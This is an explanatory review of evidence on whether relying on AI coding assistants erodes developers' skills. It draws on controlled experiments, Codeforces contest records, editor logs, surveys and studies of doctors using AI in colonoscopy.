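Under the model, developers who debug with AI should mainly lose skill at finding causes, since AI probably does more of that work. They may still be able to read error logs, because they see plenty of them. Their first unaided bug after a long break should go worst, and they should improve quickly over the next few. Most developers don't yet use AI to troubleshoot production systems, and those who are regularly on call for production failures get the occasional practice that seems to help. They should therefore keep more of their debugging skill than colleagues who use AI as heavily but never handle outages. Finding no such difference would be evidence against lost practice as the explanation.

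Comprehension should decline least, provided that developers carefully read what agents write. The model predicts little or no loss for those who do, but developers who only check that the tests pass get almost no practice and could lose much of the skill. The gap between the two groups should therefore widen, even when both delegate the same share of their code. Both groups may lose familiarity with their own codebase much sooner.

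Design skill is the hardest to predict. Most developers make few large design decisions in a year, so they have probably never had the surplus of practice that protects an expert's debugging skill. Losing even a few of those decisions could weaken their design skill. But design is complex and realistic work, and Tatel's results suggest that people retain skill at such work relatively well. Developers could also spend the time that agents save on more design.

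This last possibility is the main argument that AI may leave experts no worse off, or even better off. In the model, practice can rise as well as fall. If a developer spends 20% more effort on design than before, and gains stay proportional to effort, design skill reaches 1.08 after two years. Debugging skill might also hold up better if agents take the routine bugs and leave the hardest 30% to the developer. If developers learn three times as much per hour from those bugs, the monthly gain is 90% of what it was, and skill after two years is 0.96. Experienced developers are well placed to learn from hard bugs because they already have the groundwork that a beginner would miss by skipping the easy ones.

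Some evidence supports the idea that experts can benefit from AI. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. While the lawyers had AI, it improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors', but on a later task without AI, the advantage was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. Riva and colleagues also report that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant went down. These results suggest that people can learn from AI output, at least when they know enough to judge it. They don't show that experts are safe from decay, because even under the pessimistic version of the model, skill would still be about 0.96 after three months, and a modest amount of learning could easily hide that loss.

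The optimistic case also requires developers to spend the saved time on harder problems, and the surveys by Mali and colleagues and by Vella and Blincoe gave little sign that they do. They may spend some of it producing more code instead. If agents take over the hard bugs too, developers will lose the practice that was supposed to make up for no longer fixing the easy ones.

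## What have controlled experiments with programmers found?

The cleanest way to find out whether AI affects a skill is to randomly assign who can use it and then test everyone without it. Researchers have done this with programmers, students and members of the public, but most sessions lasted less than an hour and most tests measured how well people had learned something new.

### Learning a new library

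*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how programmers learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming in Python. Asynchronous code lets a program do other things while it waits for something slow, so the online shop could keep serving customers while the bank confirms a refund.

The 52 participants had all used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio. The researchers recruited them through a crowdworking platform and paid each of them $150. After a short warm-up exercise, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small features with Trio: a timer that printed a message every second while other code ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant that could read their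 code and write the complete solution on request. The other half had the same instructions and web search, but no AI. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as possible.

Participants took the 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find bugs in Trio code, predict what code would do, and explain the library's main ideas. The researchers left out code-writing questions so that syntax errors, which a developer can fix with a quick search, would not affect the scores.

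The group that had used AI averaged 50%, and the group that had coded by hand averaged 67%. The standardised effect was 0.738, so the typical person in the AI group scored lower than about three-quarters of the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred trials (p = 0.01). The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. With only 26 people in each group, a rough calculation puts the true standardised effect between 0.2 and 1.3.

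The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing requests. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 people working by hand ran out of time on the second feature and nobody with AI did.

The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working by hand ran into more errors, with a median of three against one for people with AI. People have to learn the library's central ideas to fix some of these errors. For example, a developer who calls one of Trio's functions but forgets the keyword "await" gets a warning and has to understand how Trio runs such functions to fix it. Someone whose AI-written code works the first time never sees the warning. This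 fits the argument that developers exercise their debugging skill by searching for causes. But the researchers had not planned the comparison between question types, and they did not control who met which errors.

The researchers also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In the first of four pilot studies, 35% of that group used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. The last pilot, with 20 people, produced an effect of 1.7, more than twice that of the main trial. Some people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax in that pilot, so the researchers added hints before the main trial. Small pilots also often exaggerate effects.

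Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, describes the participants as "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 reported at least seven years of coding experience. Both could be accurate, because people may count years of coding at university or as a hobby. People without AI scored higher on average in all three experience bands (one to three years, four to six, and seven or more), although the lowest band contained only four people. Even people with long general programming experience apparently learned less about Trio when they had AI.

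Anthropic sells coding tools, including the agent Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to hope for a reassuring result. The main finding is more credible because it goes against that interest. The researchers also registered their plan and grading rubric before the experiment and published annotated transcripts of the sessions. The company's interest matters more for the encouraging finding that some people learned well while using AI, which is also the result with the weakest evidence. Anthropic's summary emphasises this finding and points readers to "learning modes", including its own.

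### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns, based on how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
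| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a few questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

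Participants who asked only conceptual questions scored 65% on the quiz, nearly as high as the group without AI. But this doesn't establish that developers can use AI safely by asking it to explain things, because participants chose how to use the assistant. A curious or able programmer is probably more likely both to ask about concepts and to do well on a quiz. Anthropic acknowledges that certain habits were associated with better scores but that the study can't establish whether the habits caused them.

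The groups are also very small. The reported effect implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so an average of four people could easily be off by 10 points, and an average of two by 15. The difference between 39% and 35% is well within that error, and the 86% may just reflect two good programmers.

The 12 people in the three better patterns averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% of people who coded by hand. Another problem is that this compares the more engaged half of the AI group with everyone in the other group. The more engaged half of the people who coded by hand would probably have averaged above 67% too. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group to do it.

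In the recordings, nine people pasted the AI's code and nine typed it out themselves, and the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. The participants again chose their own method, but the result offers little support for the common advice that retyping generated code keeps a developer in practice.

The four people who delegated everything worked most like today's users of coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the user. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The assistant in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already well behind the best available models.

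### Two days later

A quiz taken minutes after a task can't show whether the difference lasts, so Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people again after 48 hours. They analysed 55 computer science students at one Australian university, nearly all of whom had a year or less of experience with C. The students had 30 minutes to write three short C functions, some with access to ChatGPT and the others with access to Google search with its AI features switched off.

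Students who used ChatGPT wrote better code than those who did not, earning 0.89 of the available points against 0.69, but they remembered less about it. Immediately afterwards, all the students answered ten open questions from memory, and three markers scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. The ChatGPT group scored 0.41 and the others 0.53. Two days later, they scored 0.39 and 0.52 on the same questions.

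The gap between the groups therefore existed by the end of the session and hardly changed afterwards. This suggests that the students with ChatGPT had learned less, rather than forgotten faster. But the experiment was a weak test of forgetting, because neither group forgot much in two days. Answering the questions on the first day may also have helped both groups remember the answers, since retrieving information strengthens memory of it.

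The students could not remember some codebase knowledge. The questions covered general programming concepts and details of each student's own solutions, and one asked students to recall a line of the code they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85% of students without AI could do this accurately, compared with 48% of those with it. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. On average, students with ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they handed in as their own work, compared with 81% for the others.

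Differences in study time may explain some of the gap. Students with ChatGPT spent about 16 minutes on the tasks and the others about 24, which gave the others about 50% more time to absorb the material. Bergh and Vassar deliberately did not adjust for this, because saving time is one of the things AI does. Their result therefore describes what happens when students don't spend the saved time studying. Students who used the extra eight minutes for another exercise might have learned as much as those without ChatGPT.

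Not every experiment has found worse recall. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier one in which novices who learned Python with AI help wrote better code than novices who worked alone. The two groups' results did not differ significantly on tests given immediately afterward and a week later.

### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, that gave people AI for a few minutes and then removed it. One is the ten-minute experiment mentioned earlier, in which people solved fewer problems after losing their assistant. The participants were members of the public and the tasks were not programming. The experiments are still relevant because they tested fractions and reading, which most adults learned long ago, whereas nobody in the Trio trial had used Trio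 before.

In the fractions experiment, people in the AI group solved 12 problems with an assistant that already had the answers. They then lost access to it without warning and had to solve three more. They got 57% of these right and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so the researchers interpreted skipping as a sign that people had given up.

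Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying answers, so some people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group while similar people were dropped from the comparison group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a short unaided test at the start, the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, and the standardised effect fell from 0.45 to 0.20. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A reading comprehension experiment that also began with an unaided question found a larger gap, with 76% correct in the AI group against 89% in the comparison group.

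The repeat of the fractions experiment also shows why comparing people by how they chose to use AI can mislead. Participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. But the 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, while the comparison group solved 77%. Neither group had any help, so AI use can't have caused that difference. The people who didn't use the assistant were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the short test at the start had not detected this. The same kind of selection may account for some of the differences between Shen and Tamkin's six patterns.

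For the reasons given earlier, even the more reliable of these results don't show that people lost a skill. The comparison group had also just solved 11 problems by hand, so it was better warmed up. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even a day.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found less harm. In the study, 124 adults with university degrees solved puzzles that required putting six objects in order according to a set of rules. Everyone worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct position of one object at a time. Each hint cost participants a small part of their bonus, and the researchers randomly varied the price.

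In the final phase, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been given easy access to AI hints took longer, about 112 seconds a puzzle against 92 for those without AI. They had also improved less in correct placements per minute, but the evidence for this difference was weak. The hints were a fairly mild temptation, because each revealed only a sixth of the answer, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

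Wu and colleagues then found that the share of time people spent thinking before asking for a hint modestly predicted improvement, but the number of hints they requested did not. This is again an association with what people chose to do, so more capable or motivated people may have thought for longer. The result still fits the idea that handing over the reasoning to AI does more damage than using AI as such.

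### Reading code with an AI explanation

Developers who supervise agents get most of their remaining practice from reading code, so it matters what happens when AI also helps them read. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines each and could consult Google's Gemini chatbot for half of them. After reading each program, they answered four questions without AI, with the code still on the screen.

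The researchers used a method from driving research to measure how hard the students were thinking. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People react more slowly when their minds are busy. Students reacted 11.2% slower when AI was available, but they did not rate the tasks as any more or less demanding. They still reacted 6.9% slower during the questions, when they no longer had the chatbot.

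This complicates the idea that AI always reduces mental effort. Reading code, reading an explanation of it and deciding whether to trust the explanation may together take more attention than reading the code alone. But more effort does not necessarily mean more practice at understanding code, since some of it could go into switching between two windows.

The quiz was too easy to settle whether AI affected how well the students understood the code. Scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, but about half of the attempts got full marks, which left little room for a difference to appear. In comments afterwards, most students described using the explanation as a guide while they read the code, but roughly a quarter had let it replace much of the reading. One wrote that they "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". White and colleagues followed each student for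 a single session, so the experiment can't show the effects of working this way for years.

### A trial with professionals

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. By contrast, 95% of the 151 participants in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) were professional developers, and the typical participant was in their forties. The trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common.

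The experiment had two stages. In the first, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, and about half of the 76 submissions were written with AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 other developers one of these programs to extend without AI. If AI had led the original developers to write code that was hard to understand or change, the developers who inherited it should have been slower or produced worse code.

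The median developer took 136 minutes to extend a program written with AI and 173 minutes to extend one written without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had wanted 128 developers in the second stage, and with 75 they had little more than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Their estimate for extending code from regular AI users ranged from 45% faster to 33% slower.

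This is mildly reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show whether the developers who used AI lost any skill. Borg and colleagues tested how easily other developers could change the program. A developer could hand over clean, well-organised code written by an assistant and be unable to repair it, like Ben with his refund feature. To learn about skill, the researchers would have had to test the original developers without AI. They did not measure codebase knowledge either, because everyone in the second stage was new to the program.

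The second stage couldn't have detected earlier deskilling either. To reduce the risk of participants breaking the rules, the researchers put people who preferred working with AI in the first stage and let them use it. The developers who worked unaided were mostly those who did not habitually use AI, so the people most likely to have lost skill were largely missing from the only unaided task.

### What the experiments imply for experts

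To detect deskilling, an experiment needs people who already have the skill, enough time using AI for disuse to weaken it, and a test of the same skill without AI. The table compares each experiment with these requirements.

| Study | People | Time with AI | What people did without AI | Did they have the skill already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, over half with seven or more years of coding | Up to 35 minutes | Answered questions about Trio | No, Trio was new to them |
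| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | About 16 minutes | Recalled programming concepts and their own solutions | Mostly not |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,058 adults, after exclusions | 10 to 15 minutes | Solved fractions or answered reading questions | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 adults | 20 minutes | Solved logic puzzles | No, they were still improving |
| White and colleagues | 20 students | A few minutes per program | Answered questions about Java code | Partly |
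| Borg and colleagues | 75 developers, mostly professionals | None in the unaided stage | Extended somebody else's code | Yes, but few used AI habitually |

Only Liu and colleagues gave people AI and then tested a skill they already had, and they did so after 15 minutes. Even in the pessimistic version of the model in the previous section, skill barely falls in the first month, so an hour with an assistant would have almost no effect on it. The gaps in these experiments must therefore have some other cause, such as learning less, giving up sooner or having less recent practice than the comparison group, and they would be just as large if experts never lost a skill they had mastered. Finding no gap after an hour also wouldn't show that people keep their skills after three years of using agents. The patent-lawyer trial lasted three months, which is closer to the time needed, but it took place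 in another profession.

The finding about new material does carry over to experienced developers. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, even people with seven or more years of coding learned less about Trio with AI, and senior developers have to learn new libraries, languages and codebases throughout their careers. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work that relies on well-developed skills while making it harder to learn new ones, though it says this needs more research. It also doesn't know whether a score on an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill.

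If the effect lasts, people could mistake it for deskilling. Suppose the shop adopted a new payment library in 2026 and an agent wrote all the code that uses it. When refunds started to fail inside that library, Ana would be slow to find the cause. Her manager might conclude that years of using AI had made her worse at debugging, when the real reason was that she had never learned the library.

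## What do multi-year records and developers' own reports show?

Evidence of deskilling has to come from people who have used AI for years. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that long on programmers. Researchers have instead used contest results, logs from code editors, and developers' own reports.

### Eight years of contest results

The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on short puzzles and enter timed contests several times a week. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. Each contest changes a user's rating, which depends on whom they beat, as in chess. Practice doesn't affect the rating, and users can practise with any AI tool. Codeforces banned AI from its contests in September 2024 but can't check whether people comply.

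About a quarter of these users had also reached the finals of either the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is for individuals who qualify through national olympiads. Both normally hold their finals in person under supervision, without personal devices or outside help, so the results measure performance without AI.

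No record exists of who used AI to practise, so Yao inferred it from people's submission patterns. Someone who solves a puzzle alone usually submits a program that fails, looks for the bug and tries again, perhaps several times. Someone who gives the puzzle to a chatbot often succeeds on the first attempt. If the chatbot's program fails, they may struggle to fix code they didn't write, so they are less likely to try again within minutes. Yao therefore combined three measures, with roughly equal weight, into a score called the "AI-prompt signature". The score is higher for users who solve more puzzles on the first attempt, typically make fewer attempts per solved puzzle, and less often retry within thirty minutes of a failure.

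The main comparison covers the 6,690 users who kept practising after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each of them, Yao subtracted the average rating before the release from the average rating after it, and then estimated this equation:

rating change = constant + θ × signature + γ × earlier rating

The equation includes the earlier rating because weaker users tended both to have stronger signatures and to gain more points. Among the 5,283 users who had not reached either final, θ (theta) was −12.24. A user whose signature was one standard deviation (1.48) stronger therefore gained about 18 fewer points (12.24 × 1.48), which is about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. Among the 1,407 finalists, θ was only −2.41, which is consistent with zero.

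Yao attributes the difference to how people use AI. Some let it solve the puzzle and get little practice, while others ask it for hints and explanations and keep working. Codeforces has both kinds of user, but those who depend on AI for answers are unlikely to get through qualifying rounds without it. If this explanation is right, a stronger signature among the remaining contestants should indicate good practice.

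To test this, Yao measured how far 444 people who competed in the ICPC finals between 2023 and 2025 had moved towards the signature since before ChatGPT. Among contestants who entered their first rated Codeforces contest after mid-2021, those who had moved further tended to have higher team scores, although the link fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The link was also small, as a move one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 for these contestants' teams.

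### Does the contest record show lost skill?

The signature may not measure AI use well. It was stronger among newer users, but the timing of the change doesn't match the arrival of AI tools. Long-standing users didn't change their habits when ChatGPT came out. People who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, succeeded on the first attempt about as often as later entrants at the same career stage. The newest and oldest groups did not differ on the easiest puzzles, which AI would have solved most reliably, and differed most on fairly hard ones. Yao accepts that AI alone doesn't explain the shift. The signature isn't simply a sign of ability, because before AI the stronger programmers showed slightly less of it, but people who looked up solutions elsewhere, or who lost interest and stopped retrying, would produce a similar pattern.

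Among the ordinary users, Yao also found no link between moving towards the signature over time and gaining fewer points, which weakens the case that AI slowed people's progress. The 18-point shortfall comes from comparing different people, and those with strong signatures may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about improving.

The finalists had coaches, teammates and curated problems, which could have protected their ratings regardless of how they used AI. They were also more likely to be excluded for practising too little since ChatGPT's release (43% against 34% of the others). When Yao relaxed the activity requirement, which brought some of them back, finalists with stronger signatures also gained fewer points (p = 0.040). The ICPC result rests on 80 scores from 67 recent entrants, and it too became unreliable when Yao included less active contestants.

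Another limitation is that ratings are relative. If every Codeforces user lost a tenth of their ability over three years, each would still beat the same people, so nobody's rating would show the loss. The comparison can only show whether people with strong signatures fell behind people with weak ones. The contests are also unsupervised, so a user could keep up their rating by using AI during them.

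For experienced developers, the most relevant users are those who were competing before AI tools existed. Yao repeated the analysis for each group of entrants. The table gives the results in rating points for a signature one standard deviation stronger, with the 95% range in brackets.

| First rated contest | Users analysed | Ordinary users | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | 1,616 | −6 (−16 to +5) | −4 (−21 to +13) |
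| 2019 to June 2021 | 3,861 | −16 (−25 to −7) | 0 (−15 to +15) |
| June 2021 to 2024 | 1,213 | −34 (−51 to −17) | +20 (−30 to +71) |

The shortfall is largest among people who learned to compete while AI was available, and it is small and may be zero among those who started before 2019. This pattern fits impaired skill formation better than deskilling. Yao uses "erosion" to mean impaired formation, in which skill grows more slowly than it would have with full practice.

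The small result for the oldest group is mildly reassuring about experts, but more than half of the users who started before 2019 are missing from it. Most of them had practised too little since ChatGPT for Yao to measure their signatures. If disuse wears down skill, they are the most likely to have lost it. Codeforces puzzles also cover only part of a developer's job. They are short and have answers a computer can check, so they don't test whether Ana can find a fault in a large, unfamiliar program or design a refund service.

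### Two years of editor logs

Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed logs from working developers and found that those who used JetBrains' AI assistant typed and deleted more. Their monthly count of deletions rose by about 102 each month, against fewer than 8 for the comparison group. They also pasted in slightly more material from outside the editor, and they switched back to the editor from other windows more and more often, while the comparison group did so less.

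None of these counts measures skill, and each could rise or fall if skill declined. Suppose Ben's debugging gets worse. He might start the debugger more often because each bug takes him longer, or less often because he sends the error message to an agent. He might delete more code because he makes more mistakes, or because he throws away poor suggestions.

The logs also exclude anyone who left programming or moved to another company's editor, because Sergeyuk and colleagues chose only devices that were active in both October 2022 and October 2024. The AI users were more active in general, and the researchers describe the differences between the groups without claiming that AI caused them. In the accompanying survey, 53 of the 62 respondents had at least six years of professional experience, but the questions covered productivity, code quality and habits, not whether respondents' skills had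 changed.

### What developers say about their own skills

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half used it for debugging every day.

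Some interviewees worried about their skills and others didn't, but Anthropic gives no figures for either group. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but added that they no longer needed those skills and that the skills could come back if necessary. Another wasn't worried, because working with AI still involved thinking problems through. A third said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts. Some engineers occasionally did a task by hand that they knew Claude could do, to stay sharp.

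Several of the stories that Anthropic presents as signs of lost practice are not about losing an established skill. One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but that this reading teaches them how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer loses that knowledge of the codebase. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it, and so never becomes an expert. This is impaired skill formation, much like that in the Trio trial. A senior engineer said that they would worry more if they were junior, because they had learned to judge code by writing it "the hard way".

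Reports of growing skills need the same care. Many of Anthropic's engineers said they could now do work outside their speciality. One, who normally worked on servers, built a complicated user interface that impressed the designers, then told them Claude had done it. The engineer performed better with AI assistance, but might not be able to build the next interface without it.

These accounts come from employees of the company that makes the tool. About half of the respondents answered messages in company chat channels, and the interviewers spoke to the first 53 people who replied, so people with strong opinions are probably overrepresented. Respondents may also have held back criticism because of their employer and because their answers weren't anonymous, which makes their admissions of decline more credible as reports of what they felt.

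Interviews elsewhere have produced more concern about the next generation of developers than evidence about the current one. For their master's thesis, *Redefining the Developer Role*, Falck and Sundell (2026) interviewed 25 people at Husqvarna, a large Swedish manufacturer. They found that developers had come to see themselves more as reviewers and software architects than as coders. They warn of an "emerging 'deskilling' threat" that could leave too few developers with deep expertise in future.

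Yu and Moon's interviews in South Korea suggest how such a shortage might arise. Senior developers used to give small bug fixes and routine features to juniors, who learned by struggling with them. Seniors now do this work with AI, so juniors lose that way of learning. But the eight juniors interviewed were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. The interviewers asked the six seniors mainly about delegating, mentoring, hiring and what juniors could do, so the study largely did not cover the seniors' own skills.

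Two 2026 surveys of professionals in Bangladesh provide figures. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 people in June and asked which people-related problems they had experienced because of AI-generated code. From a list of options, 64.2% chose skill degradation. This is the most direct figure available, but ticking an item on a prepared list takes little reflection, and the question doesn't separate respondents' own skills from their colleagues'. Only about a third of the respondents had six or more years of experience. Jahan and colleagues say that the answers don't establish any change in ability.

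In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 93.1% of 116 professional developers agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards, so the experience can't be confined to beginners. The researchers also observed and interviewed 14 developers. Their understanding of a piece of code depended on whether they had written it themselves or it followed their team's conventions, and seniority made little difference. Not understanding the code they accepted is a gap in codebase knowledge, though, and their general skill may be intact.

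Online discussion is gloomier. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* describes developers who have to use AI at work and feel they are losing the ability to do their jobs. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News and identified declining skill as one of 15 themes. However, they found the posts by searching for "AI slop", a phrase that mostly attracts critics. In their leading example of the theme, the poster is judging other people, accusing "many in our field" of letting "their brains rot away".

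A report from someone who had to work without the tool is more useful. In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) recounts how the developer Namanyay Goel noticed a change during a ChatGPT outage. Goel had stopped reading documentation and had started routinely pasting error messages into a chatbot without working out what they meant. The outage was an accidental withdrawal test, in which someone who normally uses AI has to do without it. It revealed a changed habit, but Goel may have been able to read documentation as well as ever after a day or two of practice.

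Together, these reports are good evidence that many developers feel less capable or fear they soon will. They are much weaker evidence of how much ability anyone has lost, because people can overestimate or underestimate their own skills.

### Has anyone tested working developers twice?

To check these reports, researchers would need to test the same developers without AI, then repeat the test months or years later. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with working professionals.

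The summary of a June 2026 *Scientific American* article said that studies show AI degrading the abilities of software engineers, but the only software study the article describes is the Trio trial, which tested people once on a library they had just started using. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says that at least three empirical studies support the concern about skill atrophy. But one of the studies it cites surveyed 1,032 university students, not professionals, and linked dependence on AI to mental inertia.

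*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) is more cautious about what short experiments such as the Trio trial can establish. It also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that did test people repeatedly, though not on programming. Over the weeks, participants became less accurate on new questions immediately after using AI. But no comparison group went without AI for the same period, so something else, such as boredom or harder questions, could have caused the drop.

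Several of the studies described earlier have some of the features a long-term study of skill would need. Vella and Blincoe questioned the same engineers twice, and Sergeyuk and colleagues followed the same devices for two years, but neither study tested anyone's skill. The ICPC finals in Yao's study test people without AI, and some contestants competed in more than one year. But the problems change every year, each score is for a team of three, and the contestants are university students, so their ICPC records end around when a professional career begins.

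## What happened to experts in other professions who came to rely on automation?

Nobody appears to have tested working developers without AI more than once, but researchers have tested doctors, lawyers and pilots after a period of relying on automation. These professionals are more like senior developers than the students in most coding experiments are, because they had mastered their work before the tool arrived. Some did worse without the tool, some did about as well as before, and some did better than colleagues who had never had it. The results seem to depend partly on which tasks the tool took over and whether the researchers then tested those tasks.

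### Doctors searching for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. One type, the adenoma, can become cancerous, so a standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI detection systems analyse the video during the procedure and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

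Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to assist with colonoscopies. The doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American, and they had the AI on some days but not on others. The researchers could therefore compare unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

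The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, and it treats this study as an early signal. The study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed when the AI was introduced could have caused the drop. The review lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible causes. A heavier workload that left less time for each patient could also have caused it.

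A clinic's average detection rate depends heavily on its mix of patients. In Norwegian data from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a sizeable polyp in 56% of patients returning for surveillance, such as after an earlier polyp, but in only 30% of patients with symptoms. If a clinic's share of surveillance patients fell by ten percentage points and patients with symptoms took their place, its average would fall by nearly three points without any doctor getting worse. The Polish researchers' adjustment reduces this problem, but it can cover only what the clinics recorded.

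The published range is also probably too narrow. It almost exactly matches the result of a standard calculation that treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, but the same 19 doctors performed them. If a few of those doctors had a bad few months, many of the results would drop together.

Even if the drop is real, disuse is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had used the AI for three months at most, and they were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without it. In the pessimistic version of the earlier model of practice and decay, someone who loses 70% of their practice loses about 4% of their skill in three months, but the doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. Skill in the model and detection rate aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest a faster cause, such as a change in attention. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI can leave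 doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Yao cites a similar result among recruiters, who disengaged and stopped improving when they had a high-quality AI tool.

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether such an effect lasts. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

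The experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after they lost it. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the inexperienced doctors' rate was about the same in the last phase as in the first. For experienced doctors, the estimate is compatible with a true rate after AI between about 23% and 31%, which just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one but doesn't exclude a smaller one.

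The Norwegian result doesn't necessarily overturn the Polish one, because the experienced doctors in Norway may never have relied on the AI. It did not raise their detection rate while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which critics say make up most of the extra polyps these systems find. If doctors had become less watchful for such small polyps, the Norwegian study would not have shown it.

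The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while using AI on others. In Norway, the experienced doctors did their unaided colonoscopies in the last phase about four months, on average, after their AI-assisted ones. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect fits the older finding that people relearn faded skills quickly, but it would also fit a lapse of attention.

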